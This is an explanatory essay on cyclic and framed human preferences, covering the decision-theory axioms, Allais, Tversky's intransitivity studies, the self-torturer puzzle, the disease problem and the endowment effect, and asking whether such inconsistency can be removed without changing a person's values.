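# Whether inconsistent preferences can be separated from having values

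## Preferences, values and what consistency requires

A person's preferences are inconsistent when no single ranking of the options fits them all. Someone may prefer one holiday to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. A patient may favour a treatment when the doctor quotes its survival rate but reject it when the doctor quotes its death rate. Decision theory, the study of the reasoning behind choices, has mostly treated such patterns as faults. Economists who measure welfare, philosophers who ask what a preference is, and researchers who build AI systems that learn from human choices disagree about whether people could lose these faults and still care about all the same things.

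### Choice, preference and value

In *What is (in)coherence?*, the philosopher Worsnip imagines an academic whose preferences for how to spend a free Saturday form a cycle. He can work on a new article, volunteer at a homeless shelter, or rewatch a television series, and he compares the options two at a time. He prefers writing to volunteering because the article is important enough to excuse him from the shelter, and he can write it in his pyjamas without meeting anyone. He prefers volunteering to television because it seems callous to pass over the shelter for something so trivial. But he prefers television to writing because he has had a long week, writing is hard, and morality does not oblige him to write.

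His choice is whatever he does on the day. In Worsnip's example, he first compares the article with the shelter and stops considering the shelter, then compares the article with television and ends up watching television. An observer who inferred his preferences from that choice would conclude that he prefers television to volunteering, when in fact he prefers volunteering.

A preference is an attitude of favouring one thing over another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) traces the attempt to define preference by choice alone to the economist Paul Samuelson, who proposed it in 1938. Some economists still define it this way. Most philosophers take a preference to be a state of mind that helps to explain choices, partly because people have preferences about things they can't choose, such as which lottery prize they win, and partly because a choice also depends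 on what the chooser believes. The difference matters for consistency. If preferring is just choosing, nobody can lack a preference between two options, since a person who has to pick will pick one.

The academic's values are the things he cares about and treats as reasons for each of his preferences: his work, rest, and people with nowhere to sleep. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) call preference a "thin" concept because it shows that one option ranks above another but not why. Values such as health or beauty are "thick" because they describe a thing as well as commend it. Someone who knew only the academic's three preferences could hardly guess how he would rank a fourth option, such as cooking for a sick friend, but could make a decent attempt if they also knew his reasons. The researchers therefore think AI systems should learn more about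 people than how they rank options.

The academic's individual values are ordinary, and he can care about work, rest and strangers at once without contradiction. He can also consistently prefer television for comfort and the shelter for decency, because these are partial preferences, each made in one respect. The requirements of consistency apply to total preferences, his verdicts with everything taken into account. His preferences on Saturday are inconsistent because three of these verdicts form a circle.

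### The axioms and the theorem

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the standard requirements for consistent preferences in 1944. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out four, including completeness and transitivity. Completeness means that, for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The academic's preferences over his three options are complete but not transitive.

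A utility function assigns numbers to options so that preferred options get higher numbers. When the list of options is finite, such a function exists if and only if the preferences meet these two conditions. No utility function fits the academic's preferences, because writing would need a higher number than volunteering, volunteering a higher number than television, and television a higher number than writing.

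Numbers of this kind show only the order of a person's preferences. Von Neumann and Morgenstern, and the philosopher Frank Ramsey before them, used gambles to measure how much more a person likes one thing than another. Suppose a colleague of the academic ranks writing first, volunteering second and television last. We offer her a choice between volunteering for certain and a lottery that yields writing with probability *p* and television otherwise, and we adjust *p* until she is indifferent. If she is indifferent when *p* is ¾, volunteering lies three quarters of the way from television to writing. With television at 0 and writing at 1, its utility is ¾ × 1 + ¼ × 0 = ¾. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as on a thermometer.

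Measuring in this way presupposes two further conditions. One is continuity, which means that if a person ranks A above B and B above C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B. It follows that any outcome, however terrible, can be worth risking for a modest gain if the chance of it is small enough. Many people balk at this when the outcome is death and the gain is ten dollars, yet they would cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar note, which carries a small risk of being killed.

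Independence means that a component shared by two gambles should make no difference to which one a person prefers. The economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known case against it. Someone draws one of a hundred tickets, and the prizes are as follows.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| Gamble 2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Gamble 3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
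| Gamble 4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer gamble 2 to gamble 1, since they see no point in risking a certain $2,400, and prefer gamble 3 to gamble 4, since they may leave with nothing either way. The last column is the same within each pair, and without it the two pairs are identical. If *u* is utility, the first preference requires 0.34*u*($2,400) to be greater than 0.33*u*($2,500) + 0.01*u*($0), and the second requires it to be smaller. No utility function can meet both requirements. Many people who understand this arithmetic still see nothing irrational in having both preferences.

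Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms, then some utility function represents her as maximising expected utility. That means she always prefers the lottery with the higher average utility, where the utility of each prize is weighted by its probability. They also proved the converse, so no such function exists for anyone who breaks even one of the axioms.

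The theorem is a mathematical result about which preferences a certain kind of function can represent. None of its premises concern what anyone ought to prefer, so its conclusion doesn't either. A critic who thinks the academic is irrational needs a separate argument, such as the money pump argument that a trader could drain his money through a series of swaps he would willingly accept. The theorem also doesn't imply that coherent people calculate expected utilities in their heads, or that what they want is good, since a person who consistently preferred cruelty to kindness could satisfy every axiom.

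The theorem also assumes that an option remains the same however someone describes it. Tversky and Kahneman, in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, call this invariance and say theorists assume it tacitly because it is so basic. Many theorists have given up independence and some have given up transitivity, but according to the paper everyone accepts invariance as a norm. People still violate it when their choices change with the description, which is called a framing effect. In a study that Tversky and Kahneman report, 18% of respondents favoured radiation over surgery for lung cancer when they read the results as survival rates, and 44% did when they read the same results as death rates.

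It is not always obvious whether two descriptions refer to the same option. The encyclopedia's entry on preferences describes a dinner guest, Erna, who declines the last apple in the fruit basket but would take it if there were an orange beside it. She is being polite, and taking the last piece of fruit is a different act from taking one of two, so the orange only appears to reverse her preference between an apple and nothing. Similarly, if "television instead of volunteering" and "television instead of writing" are different options, the academic's preferences are no longer circular. The philosopher John Broome defends transitivity in this way. He argues that an alternative should make an option more or less desirable only if it changes what the option is like for the chooser, in which case the option's description should include that change. The philosopher Larry Temkin replies that different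 features can properly matter in different comparisons, so there may be no reason to expect transitivity.

If Broome's defence lets any difference in context count as a difference between options, no set of preferences can violate the axioms, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory notes that they then become useless as a standard. To keep them useful, someone has to decide which differences a person can reasonably care about. Erna's politeness seems to qualify, but the wording of a survival statistic does not. That decision is a judgement about values, and every accusation of inconsistency depends on such a judgement.

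### Variability, incompleteness and change of mind

Several things look like inconsistency from outside. One is what the psychologists Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober call variability, when a person does not want the same thing at all times. *Transitivity of Preferences* gives the example of a student, Jim, who keeps offering his adviser a choice between two meeting places. She picks the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center, each 20 times out of 30, so her preferences seem to go in a circle. But she teaches in a different building on each of three days and always picks the nearer place. Her ranking on any given day is transitive, and the cycle appears only when the choices from all three days are added together.

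Variability cannot explain every inconsistent pattern of choices. Another student's adviser chooses the alumni center over the library 90% of the time and the library over the coffee shop 90% of the time. He must therefore hold both preferences at least 80% of the time, and if his rankings are transitive, he must choose the alumni center over the coffee shop at least that often. He does so only 70% of the time. No mixture of transitive rankings produces those figures, so his preferences are the ones that deserve suspicion.

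Preferences can also be incomplete. Suppose the academic has no preference between the article and the shelter, but doesn't find them equally good either. If he were indifferent, adding a free lunch at the shelter should make him prefer it. If he still has no preference, he has a preferential gap. This breaks the completeness axiom, but none of his judgements contradict each other, because he has not reached one about this pair. Many theorists hold that rationality does not require him to. The usual, weaker requirement, which goes back to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, is that it should be possible to fill the gaps without breaking transitivity or the other rules. Some gaps close in exactly one way with more information or thought, and others could close in several ways. Some may never close, as when a person cannot say whether the loss of the pyramids would be worse than the extinction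 of the giant panda.

People can change their minds without breaking the axioms, which constrain only the preferences someone holds at one time. A man who wants to write on Monday may want to watch television by Saturday. Sometimes only his beliefs have changed. When he hears that the shelter is short of staff, he ranks volunteering higher, though he cares about the same things as before. Sometimes his values change, as when he stops caring about his career. Any proposal to make his preferences consistent has to respect this difference. A procedure that did so by making him care less about the homeless would change his values, so it would not separate the inconsistency from them.

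### Three questions and three positions

Whether inconsistency can be separated from having values is several questions. One is whether someone could have values without having inconsistent preferences. The academic's colleague, who ranks writing, volunteering and television in a consistent order, seems to be such a person. Anyone who denies that this is possible has to say what she lacks, and measurements of human brains will not settle whether she lacks it.

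Such measurements do bear on a different question, which is whether the mechanism that produces valuing in humans also produces the inconsistency. It might, even if some other creature could value things without having inconsistent preferences. The colleague would then be conceivable, but no treatment could turn the academic into her without disturbing the process by which he comes to value anything.

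There remains the question of whether a given person's inconsistency has one repair that keeps his values. The academic can break his circle by reversing any one of its three preferences:

| Preference he gives up | Resulting ranking | Consideration he overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Writing over volunteering | Volunteering, television, writing | The importance of his work |
| Volunteering over television | Television, writing, volunteering | The callousness of ignoring the shelter |
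| Television over writing | Writing, volunteering, television | His need for rest |

Each ranking is transitive and preserves two of his original preferences, and the axioms give no reason to pick one over another. If his values already favour one of them, he can discover which. If they do not, choosing a ranking is partly a fresh decision about what matters to him. The philosopher Robert Nozick thought that deliberation is generally like this, with people assigning weights to their reasons as they decide.

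Three positions recur in the debate. One is that inconsistency can be removed. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, say that economists commonly respond to the findings of psychology by treating departures from the theory as mistakes and reconstructing the preferences people would have acted on had they reasoned correctly. On this view, the academic has a true ranking that tiredness or inattention hides from him. These critics object that the method tacitly assumes a rational agent inside each person, cut off from the world by that person's psychology.

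A second position is that coherence is part of having preferences at all. The philosopher Donald Davidson compared preference with length. If "longer than" were not transitive, it would be unclear what anyone meant by measuring length, and he thought interpreters should likewise read "preferred to" so that it is transitive. This position can still allow some inconsistency. Worsnip accepts that the academic can have all three preferences, as long as he is never clearly aware of them all at once.

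The remaining position is that some inconsistency is part of valuing itself. On this view, people care about several things that no common scale measures, and they form an overall preference when a choice comes up, guided by whatever the comparison makes prominent. Making the academic's preferences consistent would then stop him responding to something he cares about. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept much of this picture, including the claim that people construct preferences from their values, but they infer mainly that preferences are incomplete, which is a weaker conclusion than that they are cyclical. A result by Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences, comes closer to supporting this position. They showed that no rule for combining a person's preferences in each respect into an overall ranking meets four plausible conditions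 and also makes that ranking complete and transitive. A person's preferences can therefore be orderly in every respect without there being an acceptable way to make them orderly overall. Defenders of coherence can answer that one of the four conditions should be dropped.

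## Cyclic preferences and where they come from

The academic's cyclic preferences are imaginary, but psychologists have found similar ones in real people, and philosophers have invented characters who seem to have good reasons for theirs. Some cycles come from a shortcut that a person could drop without changing what they care about, while others seem to come from the person's values.

### Ignoring small differences

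Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, set out to produce cycles on purpose. He offered Harvard undergraduates repeated choices between two of these gambles at a time:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

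Each gamble's card showed the prize as a number and the chance of winning as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected some students to find neighbouring discs so alike that they would choose by prize, taking a over b, b over c, and so on down to e. The discs for a and e look clearly different, so he expected the same students to choose e over a for its better chance of winning, which would make their preferences cyclic.

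Tversky tried out 18 students and kept the eight who leaned this way. Over five weekly sessions, each chose between every pair of gambles 20 times. One student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 80%, c over d 95%, and d over e every time, yet chose a over e only 25% of the time. Six of the eight had a cycle in their majority choices. In a shorter test of 36 other students, 13 showed the pattern with these gambles, but only 6 did when he doubled the steps in probability, as one would expect if small differences were the cause.

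The students seem to have chosen by the chance of winning, unless the difference was too small to bother with, in which case they chose by the prize. Theorists call this kind of rule a lexicographic semiorder, and it can seem sensible. *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?* (Bar-Hillel and Margalit, 1988) adapts an example from Tversky in which an employer cares most about intelligence but knows that IQ tests are imprecise. She treats scores within three points of each other as equal and then chooses by experience. One applicant has an IQ of 115 and seven years' experience, a second has 117 and three years, and a third has 120 and none. She prefers the first to the second and the second to the third, but the third to the first.

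In a second experiment, Tversky had students choose between college applicants, and nobody noticed a cycle in their own choices. A few flatly denied having one and asked to see the record. One student said he must have made a mistake when he saw his choices, but when Tversky explained the rule, the student called it a reasonable way to choose. He endorsed both transitivity and a method that violates it, apparently without seeing that they conflict.

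Someone who scored each gamble separately and then compared the scores could never have cyclic preferences. The main drawback of this method is the effort it takes. Scoring a gamble means weighing a prize against a probability, whereas comparing two prizes is easy because both are in dollars. Tversky doubted that the students were irrational to use the easier method. A shortcut may nearly always match what a person would prefer after full thought, and he had designed these gambles to be exceptions.

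He gives the example of a man buying a car for $2,089. The man adds power steering, a radio, power brakes and other extras, each at a price that seems negligible next to the car's, until the total is $2,593. Then he realises he would rather have the basic car than spend $504 on extras. Dropping them wouldn't change how much he cares about comfort and money, so his cycle looks separable from his values. *Holistic Versus Analytical Processing* describes four experiments that suggest the same thing. People's choices between products were more transitive when they had thought about three people who would like each product than when they had thought about three of its features. The exercise presumably didn't change their tastes, although more transitive choices aren't necessarily closer to what someone values.

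People can have cyclic preferences even when they notice every difference between their options. In *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, Baumann (2022) imagines Fred, who is on his way to buy a $2 slice of pizza. He decides on a $4 plate of spaghetti instead, because an extra $2 hardly matters to him, and then on a $6 saltimbocca for the same reason. But he would rather have the pizza than pay $4 more for the saltimbocca. Suppose each improvement in the food is worth 3 points to him. He has a cycle if saving $2 is worth less than 3 points and saving $4 is worth more than 6, so doubling the saving has to more than double its value to him.

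Tversky proved that when people compare options feature by feature, on three or more features, their preferences are guaranteed to be transitive only if, for every feature, the weight they give a difference is proportional to its size. Baumann thinks that most important choices involve several criteria and weights that aren't proportional to the differences, and that many rational people therefore have cyclic preferences. He would still call someone irrational for having cyclic preferences among fruits if they cared only about taste.

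Fred could become consistent by counting $4 as exactly twice as important as $2. If he has merely failed to add up small sums, like the car buyer, he loses nothing by making this change. But if $2 really is trivial to him and $4 is not, he has to change how much he cares about money. If he still feels the same way after seeing the total, that is some evidence that $2 really is trivial to him.

### Several criteria and a majority

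May (1954) argued in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* that we should expect people who judge by many criteria to have circular preferences. Bar-Hillel and Margalit recount his experiment, in which 62 college students chose between three hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time.

| Candidate | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Very intelligent (1st) | Plain (3rd) | Well off (2nd) |
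| B | Intelligent (2nd) | Very good looking (1st) | Poor (3rd) |
| C | Fairly intelligent (3rd) | Good looking (2nd) | Rich (1st) |

A student who favours whichever candidate is better on most criteria prefers A to B for intelligence and wealth, B to C for intelligence and looks, and C to A for looks and wealth. Seventeen of the 62 students had a cycle. That count alone is little evidence that the cycles weren't random, because about a quarter of the students, 15 or 16, would have had one if they had all tossed a coin for each answer. But random cycles would run in either direction equally often, and all 17 ran in the direction that majority rule predicts. The chance of 17 random cycles all running in the same direction is about 1 in 65,000.

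Voters have the same problem. If three voters rank the candidates by intelligence, looks and wealth respectively, majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, although each voter's ranking is transitive. This is the Condorcet paradox, named after the eighteenth-century mathematician who described it. Few people would call the voters irrational, but it is less clear that one person can use the same excuse. Each voter is entitled to an equal say, whereas a student is free to decide that looks matter more than wealth, or the reverse. Counting how many criteria favour each candidate also ignores the size of the differences, so the gap between very good looking and plain counts for no more than the gap between rich and well off.

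Majority rule is still hard to resist when a person has little else to go on. Bar-Hillel and Margalit imagine two options that differ on twelve equally important criteria, where only the rank order on each is known. If one option is ahead on eleven of the twelve, it seems obviously better. Yet even a rule that requires this large a majority can produce a cycle once there are twelve options.

To remove the cycle, a student has to decide how much intelligence is worth how much wealth, or let one criterion decide the ranking. Of the 45 students without a cycle, 21 ranked the candidates from most to least intelligent. We can't tell from their rankings whether they cared only about intelligence or also cared about looks and wealth but set them aside to reach an answer. A student who already has a way to weigh the criteria against each other only needs time to apply it, but one who doesn't must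 make a new judgement about what matters in order to become consistent.

Bar-Hillel and Margalit conclude that removing a cycle can sometimes be worse than keeping it. Nurmi, in *Making sense of intransitivity, incompleteness and discontinuity of preferences*, likewise thinks it can be reasonable to have cyclic preferences over three universities that differ in research, teaching and influence outside academia. That seems right as an account of how someone might honestly judge them in pairs, but it doesn't help a student with offers from all three decide which to accept.

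### When the comparison decides what matters

The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who wears a device that gives him a constant electric current, set by a dial that goes from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may turn it up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never turn it down. As White (2017) restates the puzzle, this self-torturer can't feel any difference between neighbouring settings, so he always prefers the next one, where he feels no worse and is richer. Yet at 1,000 he is in so much pain that he would give back all $10 million to turn the device off.

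Tversky's students could have looked more closely at the discs, but the self-torturer has no overlooked detail to examine. He cares about comfort and money, as most people do, and his cycle seems to follow from those two concerns without any mental shortcut.

The main reply is that some neighbouring settings must feel different, even if he can't tell by comparing them directly. Suppose 40 is the lowest setting he can tell apart from 0. Then he can't tell 39 from 0, so he can detect a difference between 39 and 40 by comparing each of them with 0. Arithmetic points to the same conclusion. If the pain at 1,000 is worse than losing $10 million, the average step adds pain worse than losing $10,000, and at least one step must be a bad bargain. A defender of the cycle will answer that this arithmetic assumes the badness of the whole is the sum of the badness of the steps, when a step that nobody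 can feel may not be bad at all.

If the reply is right, the self-torturer gives up only the false belief that no step ever makes him feel worse. He still can't tell by feel which step to refuse, so his stopping point will be somewhat arbitrary. Quinn's own solution leaves the cyclic preferences as they are. *The Real Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* reports that he held that a reasonable plan still binds a person who correctly foresaw everything that came later, including his own preferences. The man could plan to stop at 15 and do so while still preferring 16, which would spare him most of the pain.

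Temkin thinks that cycles can arise even when the differences between options are all obvious. Most people would rather suffer a pain than a slightly milder one that lasts several times as long. A long chain of such comparisons leads from two years of torture to something like the itch of a mosquito bite lasting throughout an extremely long life, and each step favours the shorter, more intense pain. But almost everyone would choose the itch over the torture. Duration seems to matter most when comparing neighbouring options in the chain, and intensity when comparing its two ends. On Temkin's view, the importance of a factor can depend on which options are being compared, so an option need not have a fixed degree of goodness independent of the comparison.

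Opponents reply that how good or bad a pain is depends only on what that pain is like. If so, "worse than" has to be transitive, and at least one judgement in the chain is wrong. They can add that nobody has a reliable sense of what an itch lasting for centuries would be like. This is plausible, but they still cannot point to a step that looks wrong on its own. They infer that there is a mistake from transitivity, which is the principle Temkin questions.

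Some aims clearly depend on the alternatives. Bar-Hillel and Margalit describe three runners whose times vary so that A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. A gambler who always backs the likelier winner of a two-runner race will back A against B, B against C, and C against A. His aim never changes, and any other pattern of bets would serve it worse. The tastiness of three pies could vary from day to day with the same odds, but cyclic preferences among the pies are less convincing. A diner's pleasure depends mainly on the pie he eats, and he would rather have a delicious pie that isn't the best on the tray than a horrible one that is.

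Regret falls between these cases. Bar-Hillel and Margalit consider three gambles that pay as follows in three equally likely situations:

| | Situation 1 | Situation 2 | Situation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble P | $100 | $200 | $300 |
| Gamble Q | $300 | $100 | $200 |
| Gamble R | $200 | $300 | $100 |

Each gamble offers the same prizes with the same chances, so standard theories treat them as equally good. But suppose a gambler compares what she wins with what she would have won otherwise, and would rather be $100 ahead in two situations than $200 ahead in one. She prefers P to Q, because P is ahead in situations 2 and 3. She prefers Q to R and R to P for the same reason.

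She could remove this cycle by ceasing to care about what she missed, which may be good advice but would change her values. Broome's way of describing options would let her keep the feeling, since "P with Q forgone" and "P with R forgone" would count as different options. As with the dinner guest and the last apple, someone has to judge whether the difference is worth caring about.

### How common true cycles are

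Tversky said that a student preferred one gamble to another if the student chose it more than half the time. Regenwetter and colleagues object that majority choices can mislead, as they did with the adviser and her three meeting places. Their mixture model makes the objection precise. At every moment a person has some transitive ranking and chooses by it, but the ranking may differ from one moment to the next. The model sets no limits on how often each ranking occurs. It still rules some patterns out, because for any three options the proportions of choices must satisfy the triangle inequality:

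P(a over b) + P(b over c) − P(a over c) ≤ 1

A single transitive ranking can be scored by adding 1 if a is above b, adding 1 if b is above c, and subtracting 1 if a is above c. The total can reach 2 only if a is above b and b is above c but a is not above c, which transitivity rules out. So every such ranking scores at most 1, and the average over any mixture of them is also at most 1.

Suppose someone chooses a over b 60% of the time, b over c 60% of the time and a over c 40% of the time. The majority choices form a cycle, since c beats a 60% of the time. But 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.8, which satisfies the inequality, and a person with a transitive ranking every day could produce these figures over ten days:

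| Ranking, best first | Days | a over b | b over c | a over c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| b, c, a | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| c, a, b | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| a, c, b | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| c, b, a | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 6 | 6 | 4 |

This person's preferences vary but contain no cycle to remove. If the figures were instead 70%, 70% and 30%, the sum would be 0.7 + 0.7 − 0.3 = 1.1, which no mixture of transitive rankings can produce. A cyclic set of preferences gives a sum of 2, so the person must then have a true cycle at least a tenth of the time.

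Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to Tversky's data. Six of his eight students broke the inequality for at least one set of three gambles, but only one, the student who always chose d over e, did so by more than chance could readily explain. For a, d and e, that student's figures give 0.60 + 1.00 − 0.25 = 1.35. Another student broke the inequality six times, but never by more than 0.15, which could easily be chance when each figure is based on 20 choices.

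They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students. They updated the prizes to 2007 dollars and added a set of gambles with equal average winnings and another with prizes such as coffees and paperbacks. One student broke the inequality by a statistically significant margin in both sets of cash gambles, and nobody did so with the other prizes. Of 107 data sets from earlier studies, each pooling many people's choices, four showed significant violations, about what chance alone would produce. Yu, Dana and Kable (2022), in *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, also found that nearly all their participants passed, with or without brain damage.

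Passing the test doesn't prove that a person's preferences are transitive. Someone whose preferences cycle in one direction half the time and in the opposite direction the other half will choose each option in every pair 50% of the time. The sum is then 0.5, so the person passes without ever having had a transitive ranking. The statistical test also assumes that each choice is independent of the ones before it, and critics have reported evidence that this is false. These are serious problems, but fixing them would not necessarily vindicate Tversky's explanation. Birnbaum (2010) used other methods to test the idea that people ignore small differences, and found few people whose choices between gambles fitted any version of it. Ranyard, Montgomery and Luckman (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, compare this idea with accounts in which people weigh all the differences against one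 another, as Fred does.

Stronger evidence for true cycles comes from work that uses more than choice proportions or starts from different options. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* uses response times. People tend to decide faster when they clearly favour an option, so response times can reveal a preference when choices alone leave it in doubt. The method doesn't depend on a particular theory of how random error enters choices. Applied to two existing datasets of repeated choices, it showed genuine cycles in both.

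Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries with the same kind of odds as the three runners. The first lottery will probably pay more than the second, the second more than the third, and the third more than the first. For some of these lotteries, a cycle was the most common pattern of preference, even after Butler and Pogrebna considered explanations that combine transitive preferences with chance. A natural reading is that many people care about ending up with the better of the two prizes. If so, the cycles that are easiest to find are not just mistakes, and people could remove them only by caring less about how their prize compares with the other one.

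True cycles therefore seem to be rare with Tversky's gambles and common with some lotteries designed to produce them. Neither result shows how common cycles are in everyday life. Outside the laboratory, a person who has chosen b over a and then c over b seldom goes back to compare c with a, which may no longer be available. The buyer who drives home in the $2,593 car may never ask himself whether he would have preferred the basic one.

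## Framing effects and the description of options

A person's preferences can be inconsistent even when she has only two options. If she prefers the first under one description and the second under another, no single ranking of the two fits both answers. Some of these framing effects are mistakes, but in others the new description draws her attention to something she cares about, or describes what is in effect a different option.

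### The disease problem

The best-known example comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). Students imagined that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people, and chose between two programmes to fight it. One group read the programmes' outcomes described as lives saved, and another read them described as deaths.

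| Version | Certain programme | Share choosing it | Risky programme | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 students) | 200 people live | 72% | 1/3 chance that all 600 live, 2/3 chance that nobody does | 28% |
| Deaths (155 students) | 400 people die | 22% | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 do | 78% |

Both versions describe the same two programmes. Saving 200 of the 600 people, for example, means that 400 die. Each student saw only one version, so no student gave inconsistent answers. But 72% of those who read about lives saved chose the certain programme, compared with 22% of those who read about deaths. If the two groups were otherwise alike, at least half of the first group would have switched from the certain programme to the gamble had they read about deaths instead.

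Tversky and Kahneman explain the switch with prospect theory, their account of how people evaluate risks. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further unit matters less than the one before. Suppose people value a gain at the square root of its size and a loss at minus the square root of its size. Someone whose reference point is 600 deaths values saving 200 people at √200, or 14.1, and a one-third chance of saving 600 at √600 ÷ 3, or 8.2, so she prefers the certain programme. Someone whose reference point is no deaths values 400 deaths at −√400, or −20, and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths at about −16.3, so she prefers the gamble. The full theory also adjusts the probabilities, but changing the reference point is enough to reverse the preference.

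Later experiments have mostly found the same effect at a smaller size. Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated 13 psychology experiments with 36 samples of people and found this effect at 53% to 67% of its original size. Framing also shifts moral judgements. McDonald and colleagues (2021) combined 109 articles on the subject and found an average effect of half a standard deviation in studies where different people saw each frame. They also found signs of publication bias.

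The replication in Gaines's *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic* (2025) failed. The survey asked 1,000 Americans in autumn 2020 how their state should relax its COVID restrictions, with 600 deaths a week at stake. The share choosing the certain option differed by only about 5 percentage points between the two versions, which could be chance. But most other replications during the pandemic found a clear effect, and in Gaines's survey the gap was wider, 66% against 46%, among people who knew someone who had died of COVID. That group was too small for the result to be reliable, but it doesn't support the idea that people ignore the wording once the choice feels real.

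The psychologist David Mandel suggested another explanation. If readers take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400, the two versions describe different programmes, and it isn't inconsistent to choose differently between them. Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013) tested this in *Exactly* by making the wording precise, and the effect persisted.

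According to Tversky and Kahneman, people who discover such an inconsistency usually want to resolve it but often can't tell which answer to give up. Gaines repeats Kahneman's recollection that public-health officials reacted with embarrassed silence when told that their own answers were inconsistent. Tversky and Kahneman compare people in this position to a traveller who sees the relative heights of two mountains change as he moves. He knows that at least one impression is wrong, and a surveyor could tell him which. No measurement can settle how bad 400 deaths are, which is a difficulty for economists who hope to find the true preference behind a frame.

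### Mugs and prices

Ownership can change a preference as much as wording does. In *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem* (1990), Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler divided 77 students into three groups. Sellers received a coffee mug and marked the prices at which they would sell it. Choosers received nothing and marked, for each amount of money, whether they would rather have the mug or the cash. Buyers marked the prices they would pay. A second experiment, with 117 students, left the price tags on the mugs. The median valuations were as follows:

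| | Sellers | Choosers | Buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | $7.12 | $3.12 | $2.87 |
| Second experiment, with price tags | $7.00 | $3.50 | $2.00 |

Sellers and choosers faced the same choice between going home with a mug or with money, yet sellers valued the mug about twice as highly. This is usually called the endowment effect, and it also appears when no money is involved. In a class where everyone began with a mug, 89% kept it when offered a chocolate bar in exchange, while only 10% of a class that began with chocolate swapped it for a mug. Of students who simply chose between the two, 56% took the mug.

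Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler attribute the effect to loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain. When they had students trade tokens redeemable for a stated sum, buying and selling prices matched, so confusion about the procedure can't explain the gap. The gap also didn't close when students traded mugs four times in a row. They concluded that loss aversion is a fundamental characteristic of preferences rather than a mistake that experience will correct. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden find it hard to see how receiving a mug could be a good reason to value it twice as highly, but they point out that this doesn't establish whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low.

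The preferences people state can also depend on how an experimenter asks for them. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic had people choose between gambles and, separately, put a price on each. One gamble gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. Another gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Their average winnings are almost equal, at $3.95 and $3.94. People often chose the safer gamble from such a pair but set a higher price on the one with the larger prize. Tversky and Kahneman attribute this to anchoring, in which a person starts from a prominent number, here presumably the $16, and adjusts too little from it. They add that the pattern persisted when people played for real money.

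We can write such a preference reversal as a cycle. Suppose a woman chooses the safer of two gambles but prices it at $3.50 and the riskier one at $5. If the prices are accurate, she prefers the safer gamble to the riskier one, finds the riskier one exactly as good as $5, prefers $5 to $3.50, and finds $3.50 exactly as good as the safer gamble. She can break the cycle by rejecting either a price or her choice. If the anchoring explanation is right, she has most reason to doubt the price of the riskier gamble, because she anchored it on the size of the prize, which is a poor guide to what a small chance of winning it is worth.

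### Preferences made on the spot

Slovic and Lichtenstein drew the broader conclusion from such results that people often have no ready-made preference to report, and instead construct one when asked, from whatever the question brings to mind.

In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked business students to turn the last two digits of their social security number into a price, decide whether they would pay it for each of several products, and then state the most they would pay. Students whose digits fell in the top fifth offered about $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered about $16. For a cordless trackball, the averages were about $26 and $9. Yet nearly every student offered more for the keyboard than for the trackball. In other experiments, the payment people demanded for listening to an unpleasant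 noise depended on the first price they had considered, but it rose consistently with the length of the noise.

An economist who saw only one student's offers would find nothing wrong with them, so orderly answers are weak evidence that the amounts express anything settled. This also matters to developers who train AI systems on people's judgements. The students still preferred a keyboard to a trackball, whatever their digits were, and a short noise to a long one, but they had no fixed way to convert these preferences into amounts of money.

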